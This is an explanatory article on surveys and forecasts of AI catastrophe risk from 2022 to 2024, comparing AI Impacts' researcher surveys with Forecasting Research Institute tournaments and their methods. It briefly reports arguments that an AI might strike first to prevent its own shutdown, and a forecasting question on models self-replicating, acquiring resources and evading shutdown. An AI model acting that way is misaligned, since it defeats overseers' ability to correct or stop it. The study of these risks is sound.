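# Surveys and forecasts of AI catastrophe risk, 2024 to 2026

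## What the surveys and platforms measure, and their figures before ChatGPT

For about a decade, researchers have asked groups of people how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to wipe out humanity, or kill a large share of it, and published the median or average answer. Respondents include people who have published at AI conferences, forecasters with good track records, users of prediction websites and members of the public. Their estimates differ by orders of magnitude, and nobody will be able to check most of them for decades. Until then, the estimates mainly show what people think and whether their views are changing.

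That second use became more interesting after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Most forecasters now expect very capable AI sooner than they did before, and one might expect their estimates of catastrophe risk to have risen too. Checking this requires estimates from before the release and attention to what each number measures.

### Who answers

The oldest regular source is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts sent to authors at leading AI venues in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Such a survey reaches many people and starts from a defined population, so readers know which group the respondents come from, even if only some of that group replied. But each respondent answers alone, usually in one sitting, and gets no reward for being right.

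Panels and tournaments involve far fewer people than surveys do, and each participant does far more work. The Forecasting Research Institute, which the economist Ezra Karger runs with Josh Rosenberg and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, recruits both specialists and superforecasters, who were unusually accurate in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions with answers due within a year or two. The institute ran a large tournament in 2022 and in 2025 began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members are questioned repeatedly.

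Open platforms also collect forecasts. On Metaculus, anyone with an account can enter a probability and revise it later, and the site shows an aggregate called the community prediction. On a prediction market, people trade on the outcome, and the price serves as the probability. Both produce a continuous, dated series, which is useful for tracking change, but neither can reward a user for correctly forecasting extinction, because the user would not survive to collect.

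### Outcomes and horizons

"The risk from AI" can refer to several very different outcomes. The narrowest is extinction, which in the 2022 tournament meant that AI kills everyone or leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. A catastrophe there meant that more than 10% of the people alive die within five years, or about 800 million deaths at today's population. Severe disempowerment means that humanity permanently loses control over its future, though people could survive it, conceivably in comfort. AI Impacts combines disempowerment and extinction in a single question, so the answers don't show how much of the probability belongs to each.

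AI Impacts also asks a vaguer question. The policy proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the outcome as "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Extinction is only an example, so respondents decide for themselves what else is bad enough. They also answer on the assumption that someone builds AI able to outperform humans on all tasks, so a person who doubts that this will ever happen can still give a high answer.

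Under these definitions, anyone who gives extinction a 3% chance should give catastrophe at least 3%, because a collapse to 5,000 people would almost certainly involve mass death within five years. Disempowerment doesn't fit this ordering because it need not kill anyone. The tournament therefore had no exact counterpart to the 5% chance that the median AI Impacts respondent gave an "extremely bad" outcome in both 2016 and 2022.

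Karger told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that definitions of harm from AI in the earlier literature ranged from annoyance to extinction. As a result, the tournament's organisers spent roughly six months on wording.

A forecast's time horizon matters as much as the outcome it covers. The usual dates are 2030, 2050 and 2100, and some questions have no date. The probability of an outcome by a later date can't be lower than its probability by an earlier one, so the figure for "ever" should be highest. Fixed dates also complicate comparisons over time. A forecast for 2030 covers about eight years if made in 2022 and about four if made in 2026. A forecaster who gives the same answer in both years has in effect doubled the risk per remaining year. For 2100, the window has shrunk by only a twentieth, so the effect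 is small.

### Medians, means and dates

Suppose ten people give these answers, in percent: 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 5, 5, 7, 10, 10. The median, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, is 5%, and so is the mean. If the two people at 10% raise their answers to 50% and 70%, the mean triples to 15% and the median stays at 5%. If the other eight then halve their answers, the median falls by half, to 2.5%, while the mean falls only to 13.5%.

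Real answers about AI risk look much like the second version of this list, with many low numbers and a few very high ones. The mean mostly reflects the high answers, so it will rise if a minority grows more frightened, even when the median stays the same. When someone reports that "the estimate rose", it is fair to ask whether that was the median or the mean.

An estimate reflects what people knew when they gave it, so the relevant date is the fieldwork date, and publication can come years later. Participants in the 2022 tournament made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released. The institute released its report in mid-2023. The peer-reviewed version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), appeared in the *International Journal of Forecasting* more than two years after the last forecast. Readers of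 that version could easily mistake its forecasts for opinions from 2025.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, which makes it the best available baseline. It covered AI, biological threats, nuclear war and climate change. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the other half were specialists in one of those subjects.

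The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks and offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. It invited people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally". The organisers also wrote to academic labs, companies and think tanks, and asked their professional contacts to spread the word. About 500 people applied. Analysts reviewed publication records and work histories to decide who counted as an expert and in which field.

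The work had four stages. Participants first forecast alone. They then joined a team, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and could revise their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams and let them argue. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and reasoning and could revise once more. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, counts 59 questions and reports that respondents typically spent dozens of hours on them. Everyone had to answer the questions on extinction and catastrophe, and the organisers asked each participant to answer a random subset of the 45 shorter-run questions. Participants wrote more than five million words of explanation, and the organisers paid cash prizes to those whose comments their teammates voted most useful.

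The organisers could easily pay for accuracy on questions whose answers would soon be known. They set money aside for 2024 and 2030 and used a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters do best, on average, by stating what they really believe. The standard example is the Brier score, which penalises a forecaster by the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who believes an event has a 20% chance expects a penalty of 0.2(1 − *p*)² + 0.8*p*², which is smallest at *p* = 0.2.

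It is impractical to wait until 2100 to reward forecasters for accuracy. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), which the organisers wrote a few months before the start, proposed reciprocal scoring instead, which rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers. There is some evidence that this works. In an experiment that Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris, 1,500 members of the public forecast short-run events in three groups. One group had no incentive, one earned money for accuracy, and one earned money for matching superforecasters. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both beat the unpaid one. It is unknown whether the result holds for events eighty years away.

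There is a wrinkle here that summaries of the tournament tend to lose. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results jointly with the institute, lists incentives among the features that set these forecasts apart from ordinary surveys. Karger's account is more exact. On the long-run questions participants gave their own belief, which earned them nothing, and separately predicted the two groups' answers, which did. The institute's report mainly uses the unpaid beliefs. The medians for AI at the end of the tournament were these:

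| Outcome caused by AI | Group (number answering) | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The "expert" rows rest on about thirty people. With a group that small, a handful of different recruits could shift the median noticeably.

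How large the disagreement looks depends on whether you compare the two groups' estimates by ratio or by percentage points. The experts' estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2030 is 35 times the superforecasters', but only a third of a percentage point higher. Their estimate for 2100 is less than six times the superforecasters', but almost ten points higher. Both groups put nearly all of the risk after 2030.

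Experts and superforecasters gave almost the same probability of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, around 0.004% by 2100, so experts were not more pessimistic about every risk. Superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, nearly twice their figure for an AI catastrophe, but considered AI the more likely cause of extinction.

The written arguments, which Hadshar summarises, help to explain the low numbers. Sceptics doubted that scaling up existing methods would produce sufficiently advanced AI, and pointed to a long record of failed predictions. They also argued that killing all but 5,000 people would require reaching uncontacted tribes and remote islands, and saw little reason for an AI to do this. The worried side answered that AI progress had been faster than forecast, that an AI might strike first to prevent its own shutdown, and that it had several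 possible methods, including engineered pathogens and attacks on supply chains. The sceptics' point about remote populations applies much less to a catastrophe that kills 10% of people, which may be one reason why the superforecasters' catastrophe figure is more than five times their extinction figure.

### Little persuasion, and a doubt about the experts

Four months of paid debate changed the forecasts little. The median superforecaster's probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 0.5% in the first stage to 0.38% at the end, and the median AI expert's fell from 6% to 3%. The gap roughly halved, from 5.5 to about 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' figure was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve. Karger gives the narrowing little weight even though it passes a conventional test of statistical significance. Dropout is one reason to agree with him, because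 a group's median can fall without anyone changing their mind if enough members leave. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted from the full report that 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

Karger and colleagues conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views. They suggest that people looked for confirmation of what they already thought, especially where no result would ever embarrass them. As evidence, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were. The short-run questions have not settled the disagreement since. The Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 of them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* and found no correlation between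 accuracy and views on long-run risk.

The most persistent objection to the experts' figures is about the experts' ties to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good. Many in the movement regard AI as one of the gravest threats. The recruitment notice appeared on the movement's forum, and according to the full report, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of the superforecasters. Attending a meetup is only weak evidence of what someone believes, but a difference that large is hard to dismiss. Karger concedes the point. He called the experts a convenience sample, younger than most people would picture and more closely tied to effective altruism, and contrasted this with AI Impacts' practice of starting from a list of published authors.

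It is harder to say how far selection inflated the 12% and the 3%. Karger is somewhat reassured that the experts' answers resemble those in earlier studies, though people who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer those too. Selection could also have lowered the experts' figures, since the most alarmed specialists may have thought they had better things to do than spend months forecasting. Three superforecasters told Karger that they were staying away because they thought the experts were simply wrong, which would leave the superforecaster sample more worried than superforecasters in general. It is safest to treat the expert medians as the view of about thirty engaged specialists in 2022. Any difference between their medians and those of a later group of experts could come entirely from how the groups were recruited.

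In a follow-up survey in 2022, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as cheap AI able to substitute fully for human labour or an equally profound transformation, had arrived by 2070. Among the 78 superforecasters who replied, the median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 1% under that assumption, compared with 0.225% for extinction caused by AI without it. Among the experts, who numbered fewer than 25, the median rose from 2% to 6%.

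For any consistent person, the overall risk must be at least the risk given AGI multiplied by the chance of AGI. Someone who held the superforecasters' median views on both risks could therefore put at most a 22.5% chance on AGI by 2070. Yet the superforecasters' median date for an "advanced" AI system, which the tournament defined by a list of capabilities, was 2060. This doesn't prove inconsistency, because the definitions differ and medians taken across many people need not obey the rule. It does suggest that participants had not closely connected their views on when AI would arrive with their views on what it would do. Taken at face value, the conditional answers imply that a superforecaster who shared the median view in 2022, and has since become convinced that AGI will arrive well before 2070, should have raised their estimate of extinction risk about fourfold.

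## The survey of 2,778 AI researchers, October 2023

AI Impacts asked the same questions in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI before and after the release of ChatGPT, which makes it easier to check whether researchers raised their estimates. It surveyed 738 researchers in the summer of 2022, a few months before the release, and 2,778 in October 2023, almost a year after it. The median answer to most of the risk questions was 5% in both rounds. People who cite "AI researchers" on extinction are usually referring to that 5%.

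*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* appeared as a preprint in January 2024 (Grace, Stewart and colleagues) and in its final version in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025 (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues). Both versions report answers that researchers gave in October 2023. Earlier that year, two widely publicised open letters had warned about advanced AI, one of them specifically about extinction. The survey closed on 24 October, six days before the White House issued an executive order on AI and shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. If researchers' worry followed public attention, it was probably near its peak when they answered. The survey cannot show what they thought from 2024 to 2026.

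### Sampling, payment and random assignment

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, has run the survey with various co-authors since 2016. Almost all of the 2023 questions repeat those of 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so changes in wording don't affect most comparisons between years.

For the 2023 round, the team collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at one of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It found email addresses for 20,066 of them. About 1,600 addresses failed, and 15% of the remaining 18,459 people took part. In 2022 the team contacted only a random half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, and 17% replied.

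The team first wrote to two pilot groups, each with 5% of the addresses, and offered $50 (or an equivalent donation to charity) to one group and nothing to the other. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid pilot group. The survey took a median of 16 minutes, so the payment was equivalent to nearly $190 an hour.

The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so that people would not decide whether to take part based on how worried they were. However, the emails named some of the organisers and linked to earlier rounds of the survey, so a curious recipient could have worked out that it covered risk.

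To keep the survey short, the team showed most questions to only a randomly chosen fraction of respondents. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, and the lowest rate for any question was 90%. Some readers have taken the small number of answers to mean that many people refused to answer, a mistake Grace corrects in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods.

### The risk questions and their answers

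The survey asked all participants to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It then asked them to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

Towards the end of the survey, each respondent received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Half received the general version, which asked for the probability that future AI advances cause this, with no deadline. A quarter received a version about loss of control, which gave the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The remaining quarter received the general version with a limit of 100 years. The last column of the table gives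 the share of 2023 respondents who answered 10% or more.

| Question | 2022: number, median, mean | 2023: number, median, mean | 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment, general | 149, 5%, 15.7% | 1,321, 5%, 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, through loss of control | 162, 10%, 20.5% | 661, 10%, 19.4% | 51% |
| The same as the general version, within 100 years | not asked | 655, 5%, 14.4% | 41% |
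| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome of HLMI | 559, 5%, 14% | 2,704, 5%, 9% | 38% |

Researchers disagreed widely. On the general question, the mean is more than three times the median, and the middle half of the answers spans 19 percentage points. On the long-run question, one respondent in ten gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 25% chance. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

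The medians differ more than the underlying answers do. People tend to give round numbers, so a median is often 5% or 10% and can jump from one to the other. On the general question, 47% of respondents answered 10% or more and the median was 5%, while on the loss-of-control question 51% did and the median was 10%. If a median doubles in a later survey, it may only be because the share of respondents choosing a higher round number rose by a few percentage points.

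Extinction from losing control of advanced AI is one way that future AI advances could cause human extinction, so the general outcome must be at least as likely as the specific one. But the question about loss of control got the higher mean, by 3.2 points. Because the team assigned the versions at random, the two groups should have held much the same views, and going by the published standard deviations, a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. The gap ran in the same direction in 2022. Psychologists call this kind of mistake the conjunction fallacy, in which a specific story seems more probable than the broader event that includes it.

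The mean answer to the long-run question was 9%, lower than the 16.2% for the general question. One would expect it to be higher, because "extremely bad" covers at least as much as "extinction or similar" and the long-run question assumes that HLMI arrives. The answers differed even though nearly everyone who answered one of the extinction questions had answered the long-run question a few minutes earlier. The most likely explanation is that respondents had to divide 100 points among five outcomes, and so gave the worst one fewer points than they would have if asked about it alone.

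The version of the question with a 100-year limit is the closest match to the 2022 tournament's questions about 2100. Its mean answer was only slightly lower than the general version's, so researchers seem to put most of the risk within the next century. Their median answer of 5% is somewhat higher than the tournament's AI experts gave for extinction and far higher than the superforecasters gave, but the survey question also covered disempowerment.

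### 2016, 2022 and 2023 compared

The 2016 survey had 352 respondents and included the long-run question but no separate questions about extinction. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports its medians as 20% for "extremely good" and 5% for "extremely bad". The median for "extremely bad" was again 5% in 2022, as AI Impacts noted in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, and in 2023.

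Other answers show that researchers did become more worried about AI, mostly before ChatGPT's release, though the best-known number didn't reflect this. The median for "extremely good" had halved to 10% by 2022 and stayed there in 2023. The share of researchers who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Researchers also gave more importance over time to a problem described by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an advanced AI gives people exactly what they ask for and not what they want.

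Surveys of AI researchers have also produced medians other than 5%. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked NeurIPS and ICML authors about the same five outcomes. The median for "extremely bad" among their 524 participants was 2%, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers' worry may have dipped between 2016 and 2022, but it seems more likely that samples and settings that look alike can give medians that differ by more than a factor of two.

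The comparison with 2022 matters most here because that survey came before ChatGPT and the 2023 survey came after it. The mean answer to the general extinction question rose from 15.7% to 16.2%, and the mean for the loss-of-control question fell from 20.5% to 19.4%. Both medians were unchanged. Over the same fourteen months, the date by which researchers expected an even chance of HLMI moved thirteen years earlier. But each 2022 figure comes from about 150 people. The published standard deviations give the half-point rise a margin of error of just under four points either way, so the survey could have missed a real increase from 16% to 19%, though not a doubling. The 2022 survey did not include the version of the question with a deadline, where earlier arrival of HLMI should matter most.

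The mean for "extremely bad" outcomes did fall, from 14% to 9%. The share of respondents who gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance also fell, from 48% to 38%, while the median stayed at 5%. The five-point drop in the mean is too large to be noise, since chance would seldom produce a gap of more than about two points, even if the 2022 answers were as scattered as those to the extinction question.

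The addition of four venues may have contributed to the fall in the mean from 14% to 9%, but it can't plausibly account for most of it. About 58% of the 2023 participants had published at NeurIPS or ICML. If that group still averaged 14%, the other 42% would have had to average about 2% to bring the overall mean down to 9%. Researchers that much less worried should also have pulled down the means on the extinction questions, which hardly moved. Grace and colleagues report that the newcomers held similar opinions, but their published comparison is weak evidence about risk because it covers only dates for AI milestones, such as HLMI, where the two groups differed by about three months.

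Dropout is a better candidate explanation for the fall from 14% to 9%. In 2022, only 73% of the people who began the survey finished it, and 559 of the 738 answered the long-run question. In 2023, 95% finished and 97% answered that question. If unworried researchers were more likely to quit in 2022, that year's mean of 14% was too high. But even if all 179 missing people would have answered 0%, the 2022 mean would have been 10.6%, so dropout can't explain the whole fall. Dropout of this kind would also have inflated the 2022 extinction figures, in which case the answers to those questions rose modestly between the surveys, though the reported figures stayed flat.

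The mean for "extremely good" outcomes fell as well. Respondents in 2023 shifted some probability from both ends of the scale to the middle, which doesn't necessarily mean they had become less afraid. Under any combination of these readings, estimated risk did not rise sharply in the year after ChatGPT's release.

### The 85% who did not reply

The most common objection to the 5% figure is that worried people were more likely to answer. The response rate was 15%, so this could easily have happened, but that rate is not low for a survey of this kind. A 2003 analysis of 199 online surveys found a median rate of 26%, and about 10% would be expected with more than 20,000 invitations. A later survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues had a 4% response rate. A sample can still be biased when the response rate is normal, so Grace's other arguments matter more.

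She first argues that bias among people who had started the survey would not change the median. Even if the 5% who quit were exactly the least worried 5%, and another 5% who were equally unworried skipped the extinction question, the true median would be the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is also 5%. Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction.

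The team also looked up public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. Industry researchers were only 61% as common among those who replied as among those who had not, and women 66% as common. People with at least 1,000 citations and people in Asia were also less likely to take part. Most of these gaps make little difference. For example, respondents in industry and academia gave the same median. The shortage of people from Asia, if anything, lowered the result, because respondents who took their first degree there gave a median of 10% on the extinction questions, compared with 5% for those from Europe and North America.

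Grace and colleagues report that seniority had little effect. That is right for citation counts, but among respondents with more than 20 years in their field, only 48% gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of 5% or more, compared with 58% of the whole sample. The median for this more experienced group must therefore be below 5%.

Grace's best argument that activists did not skew the median rests on the answers of respondents who had hardly considered the subject. The survey asked how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose "a great deal", so roughly that share at most work on AI safety or follow it closely. Among those who chose "a little" or "very little", meaning that the topic had come up in conversation a few times at most, the median on the extinction questions was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Among those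 who had thought about it a lot or a great deal, it was 9%. Removing any activists who rushed to take the survey would therefore leave the median at 5%.

This answers the charge about activists very well, but it also raises doubt about how informative the 5% is. A respondent who can't remember thinking about the subject, and who has sixteen minutes for the entire survey, isn't reporting the result of an analysis. They may write 5% simply to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". Whether they would settle on a much smaller number after practice with small probabilities is a separate and difficult question.

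The argument also doesn't rule out bias in the other direction, from researchers who declined because they dislike this kind of research. In the 2024 round, AI Impacts gave people who declined a link to explain why. Only twelve out of tens of thousands did so, and two of them mentioned consequences they feared from the survey, such as long-term risks drawing attention away from "systemic problems". Grace suggests that such people might make up about a tenth of non-respondents, but doubts the share is that high and expects the effect to be small.

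She is right about the effect, though the margin is thin. In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least 5%. Suppose that a tenth of non-respondents stayed away on principle, that all of them would have answered below 5%, and that the other non-respondents resembled the people who replied. Then about 53% of everyone invited would be at 5% or more, and the median would stay at 5%. If the proportion were one in six, as two out of twelve would suggest, the share would fall just under half and the median would drop below 5%. Twelve volunteers are too few to show which proportion is closer to the truth, and assuming that every objector would have answered below 5% is extreme. Still, the 5% median is less certain than the sample size suggests.

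Some critics object instead to who funded and ran the survey. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also fund work on AI risk, paid for it, and Grace's group has ties to the AI safety community. Grace replies that funding for such surveys is easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone, and that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 reducing bias and then reintroduce it as a favour. In 2022 she also sent invitations under different names and logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its warnings about extinction. None consistently changed the response rate, but she says this was not a careful experiment. It also did not test whether the logos attracted people with different opinions.

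### What "extinction or similar" covers

Other complaints are about the questions themselves. The long-run question tells respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, which some researchers think concedes half the argument. None of the extinction questions describes how the disaster would happen. The loss-of-control version names a general cause, but not the steps leading from it to extinction.

The first complaint is fair, but the results suggest that the assumption did little to inflate the figures. The three extinction questions don't include the assumption, and their means are higher than the mean for the question that does. The team also tried to avoid leading respondents. It tested the questions on researchers who explained their reasoning aloud, and about half of the respondents considered everyday harms such as misinformation before the survey mentioned extinction.

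The missing mechanism is a more serious problem, because without one nobody can check the reasoning behind an answer. AI Impacts doesn't claim that these forecasts are reliable. Grace concedes that the respondents disagree so much that most of them must be far wrong, and that changes in wording that shouldn't matter affect the answers. She defends the survey on two grounds. First, governments already act on guesses about AI whenever they speed it up or restrain it, so it's better to have informed people's guesses in the open. Second, the survey refutes the once-common claim that nobody who works in AI takes the danger seriously. The second argument seems sound even if the 5% is inaccurate, because a large number of researchers gave answers well above zero.

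She also argues that the result is robust, because four differently worded questions all produced medians of 5% or 10%. The means varied more with the question, from 9% to 19.4%.

Grace and colleagues deliberately combined extinction and disempowerment in "extinction or similar", so the share for literal extinction is unknown. They note that the "extremely bad" answers were close to the extinction answers, and take this as a hint that most of the extremely bad outcomes people imagined were extinction or permanent disempowerment. This is weak evidence, because the similarity is between medians, which don't show what outcomes a person had in mind. AI Impacts has since conceded that the share for literal extinction may be low, because some respondents wrote about other dangers in their comments and AI researchers often seem more concerned about those. Grace also acknowledges that shortening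 the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead.

The survey also listed eleven worrying scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals ranked seventh by the share who chose "extreme". Of the 671 respondents asked about public fears of AI, 55% attributed those fears largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Many researchers evidently think both that the public misunderstands AI research and that the risk isn't negligible.

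A 2022 survey of computational linguistics researchers, which Grace and colleagues cite, described the damage more concretely than "extremely bad". Of its 327 participants, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. This result can't be compared with the 5% because participants judged whether such a catastrophe was plausible, not how probable it was.

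### The 2024 round

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but was slow to release the results. In *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, AlexChalk (2025) asked an online forum for something newer than the 2023 figures. Grace replied on 30 July 2025 that the 2024 results should be out soon. They were still "coming soon" when she wrote her FAQ, after the 2023 paper had been published in a journal.

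AI Impacts has now published the results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It describes this as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which is puzzling because its 2023 round had 1,198 more respondents. The rest of the title reads "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". "Sooner" suggests that expected dates moved earlier again. "Unsafe" would have described the 2022 and 2023 answers equally well, so the title doesn't show whether the median moved from 5%. The risk figures above all predate this round.

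## The 2024 attempt to reconcile worried experts and sceptical forecasters

The 2022 tournament ended with AI experts and superforecasters still far apart, and some readers suspected that the two groups had never debated the issue properly. Participants had many other questions to answer, and the superforecasters might not have heard the case for worry made well. In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested this suspicion with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) reports the results.

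### Two groups of eleven

The institute took its 11 sceptics from the tournament, where all of them had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. It chose people who had explained their forecasts well and seemed easy to work with. Nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. For the "concerned" group, it wanted 11 people likely to put that chance above 10%. It began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and then looked more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists at research organisations such as Epoch and Rethink Priorities.

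The work lasted eight weeks, from 1 April to 31 May 2023. The institute asked participants for three to ten hours a week and paid them by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

The sceptics first read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, and other material on AI risk that Open Philanthropy staff recommended. Most of them also attended three one-hour question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and ARIA, a British government research agency. The concerned group had no equivalent programme of sceptical reading and question sessions. The project was therefore a better test of how sceptics respond to arguments for concern than of how concerned people respond to arguments for scepticism.

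Both groups debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group. The pair summarised each other's views, then looked for questions that might settle their disagreement.

The participants forecast the chance of an "existential catastrophe" caused by AI before 2100. This meant either extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, in which the world's population stays below one million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. The definition is only slightly wider than extinction and much narrower than the death of 10% of humanity. It also excludes severe disempowerment, so an AI takeover that left people alive and reasonably numerous would not count.

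### Small movements, mostly for outside reasons

The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% over the eight weeks, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The sceptics' mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, mainly because the most worried sceptic lowered their forecast from 3% to 2%. The two groups' forecasts still did not overlap at the end, although the lowest concerned forecast, 2.4%, was close to the highest sceptical one.

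Debate explains little of the fall in the concerned group's mean forecast. Six members lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six cited the reaction of governments and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Based on the individual forecasts listed by Rosenberg and colleagues, these three account for about 70% of the drop. One of them went from 60% to 30%, which alone accounts for more than half of it.

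Some sceptics did respond to the exercise itself. One said on a call that they had perhaps a 50% chance of changing their forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards. The sceptic then realised that anyone who expects to raise a forecast should already have raised it, and multiplied theirs by ten, which still left it far below one in a thousand.

Fifteen of the 22 participants changed their estimate for a reason other than correcting a typing error, though the changes were very small compared with the gap between the two groups. The share who changed is not unusually low for a project of this kind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, which asked scholars about their own adversarial collaborations, found that about 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

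The two sides appear to have largely understood each other's arguments. In a closing survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked all participants for the three best arguments on each side, and the summaries mostly matched what the other side would have said. The notable exception was the claim that survival requires many things to go right, which came first in the concerned group's own list but was missing from the sceptics' summary of the concerned position. A reader spotted the omission when the institute posted its findings on a forum.

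### What a crux is worth

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's forecast. The institute wanted cruxes with answers due by 2030, and it and the participants came up with about 250 ideas. It turned 33 of them into questions for forecasts of about ten minutes each, and set aside about an hour for each of four questions. Participants estimated how likely a "yes" was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if the answer was "yes".

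The question that did most to bring the sides together was whether METR or a similar body would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can, outside the laboratory, plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

Take a concerned participant whom the report calls Yael. Yael gave existential catastrophe a 22.9% chance, gave "yes" on the METR question a 31.5% chance, and would raise the catastrophe forecast to 30.5% after a "yes". The forecast after a "no" follows from these numbers, because the two possible forecasts, weighted by their chances, must average 22.9%:

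(22.9 − 0.315 × 30.5) / 0.685 = 19.4%

The institute then uses a logarithmic scoring rule to calculate how much the answer would improve Yael's forecast on average. It compares this with the improvement from learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. For Yael, the METR question would bring about 1.4% of the improvement that certainty would, and few questions scored higher.

A second calculation estimates whether the answer would bring two people closer. Blake, a sceptic whose forecast is 0.2%, would hardly change it either way. The gap between Blake and Yael is 22.7 percentage points, and it would grow to about 30.3 after a "yes" or shrink to about 19.2 after a "no". Blake gave "yes" a 15% chance, and the institute combined this with Yael's 31.5% to get 22%. That probability gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than the current gap. Rosenberg and colleagues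 report 21.48 because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, where it shrinks by 5.35%, and apply that percentage to the 22.7-point gap.

Even that one-point narrowing depends on whose probabilities one uses. On Yael's probabilities, the gap should not narrow on average, because a consistent person can't expect their own forecast to move in a particular direction. The expected narrowing comes only from Blake's view that a "yes" is less likely than Yael thinks. The METR question reduces disagreement mainly when METR finds nothing and the concerned group becomes slightly less worried.

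The table gives each group's median answers for five of the questions. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may not be as consistent with each other as one person's answers would be.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of "yes": concerned, sceptical | Concerned forecast of catastrophe: if yes, if no | Sceptical forecast of catastrophe: if yes, if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar body finds the three abilities | 25%, 1% | 25%, 22.8% | 1%, 0.1% |
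| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20%, 3% | 6%, 32.4% | 0.1%, 0.1% |
| The tournament's median superforecaster reaches 5% | 30%, 5% | 28%, 16.7% | 1%, 0.02% |
| Major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5%, 2% | 40%, 18.9% | 0.2%, 0.12% |
| AI solves one of a set of famous mathematical problems | 10%, 20% | 20%, 23.8% | 0.12%, 0.1% |

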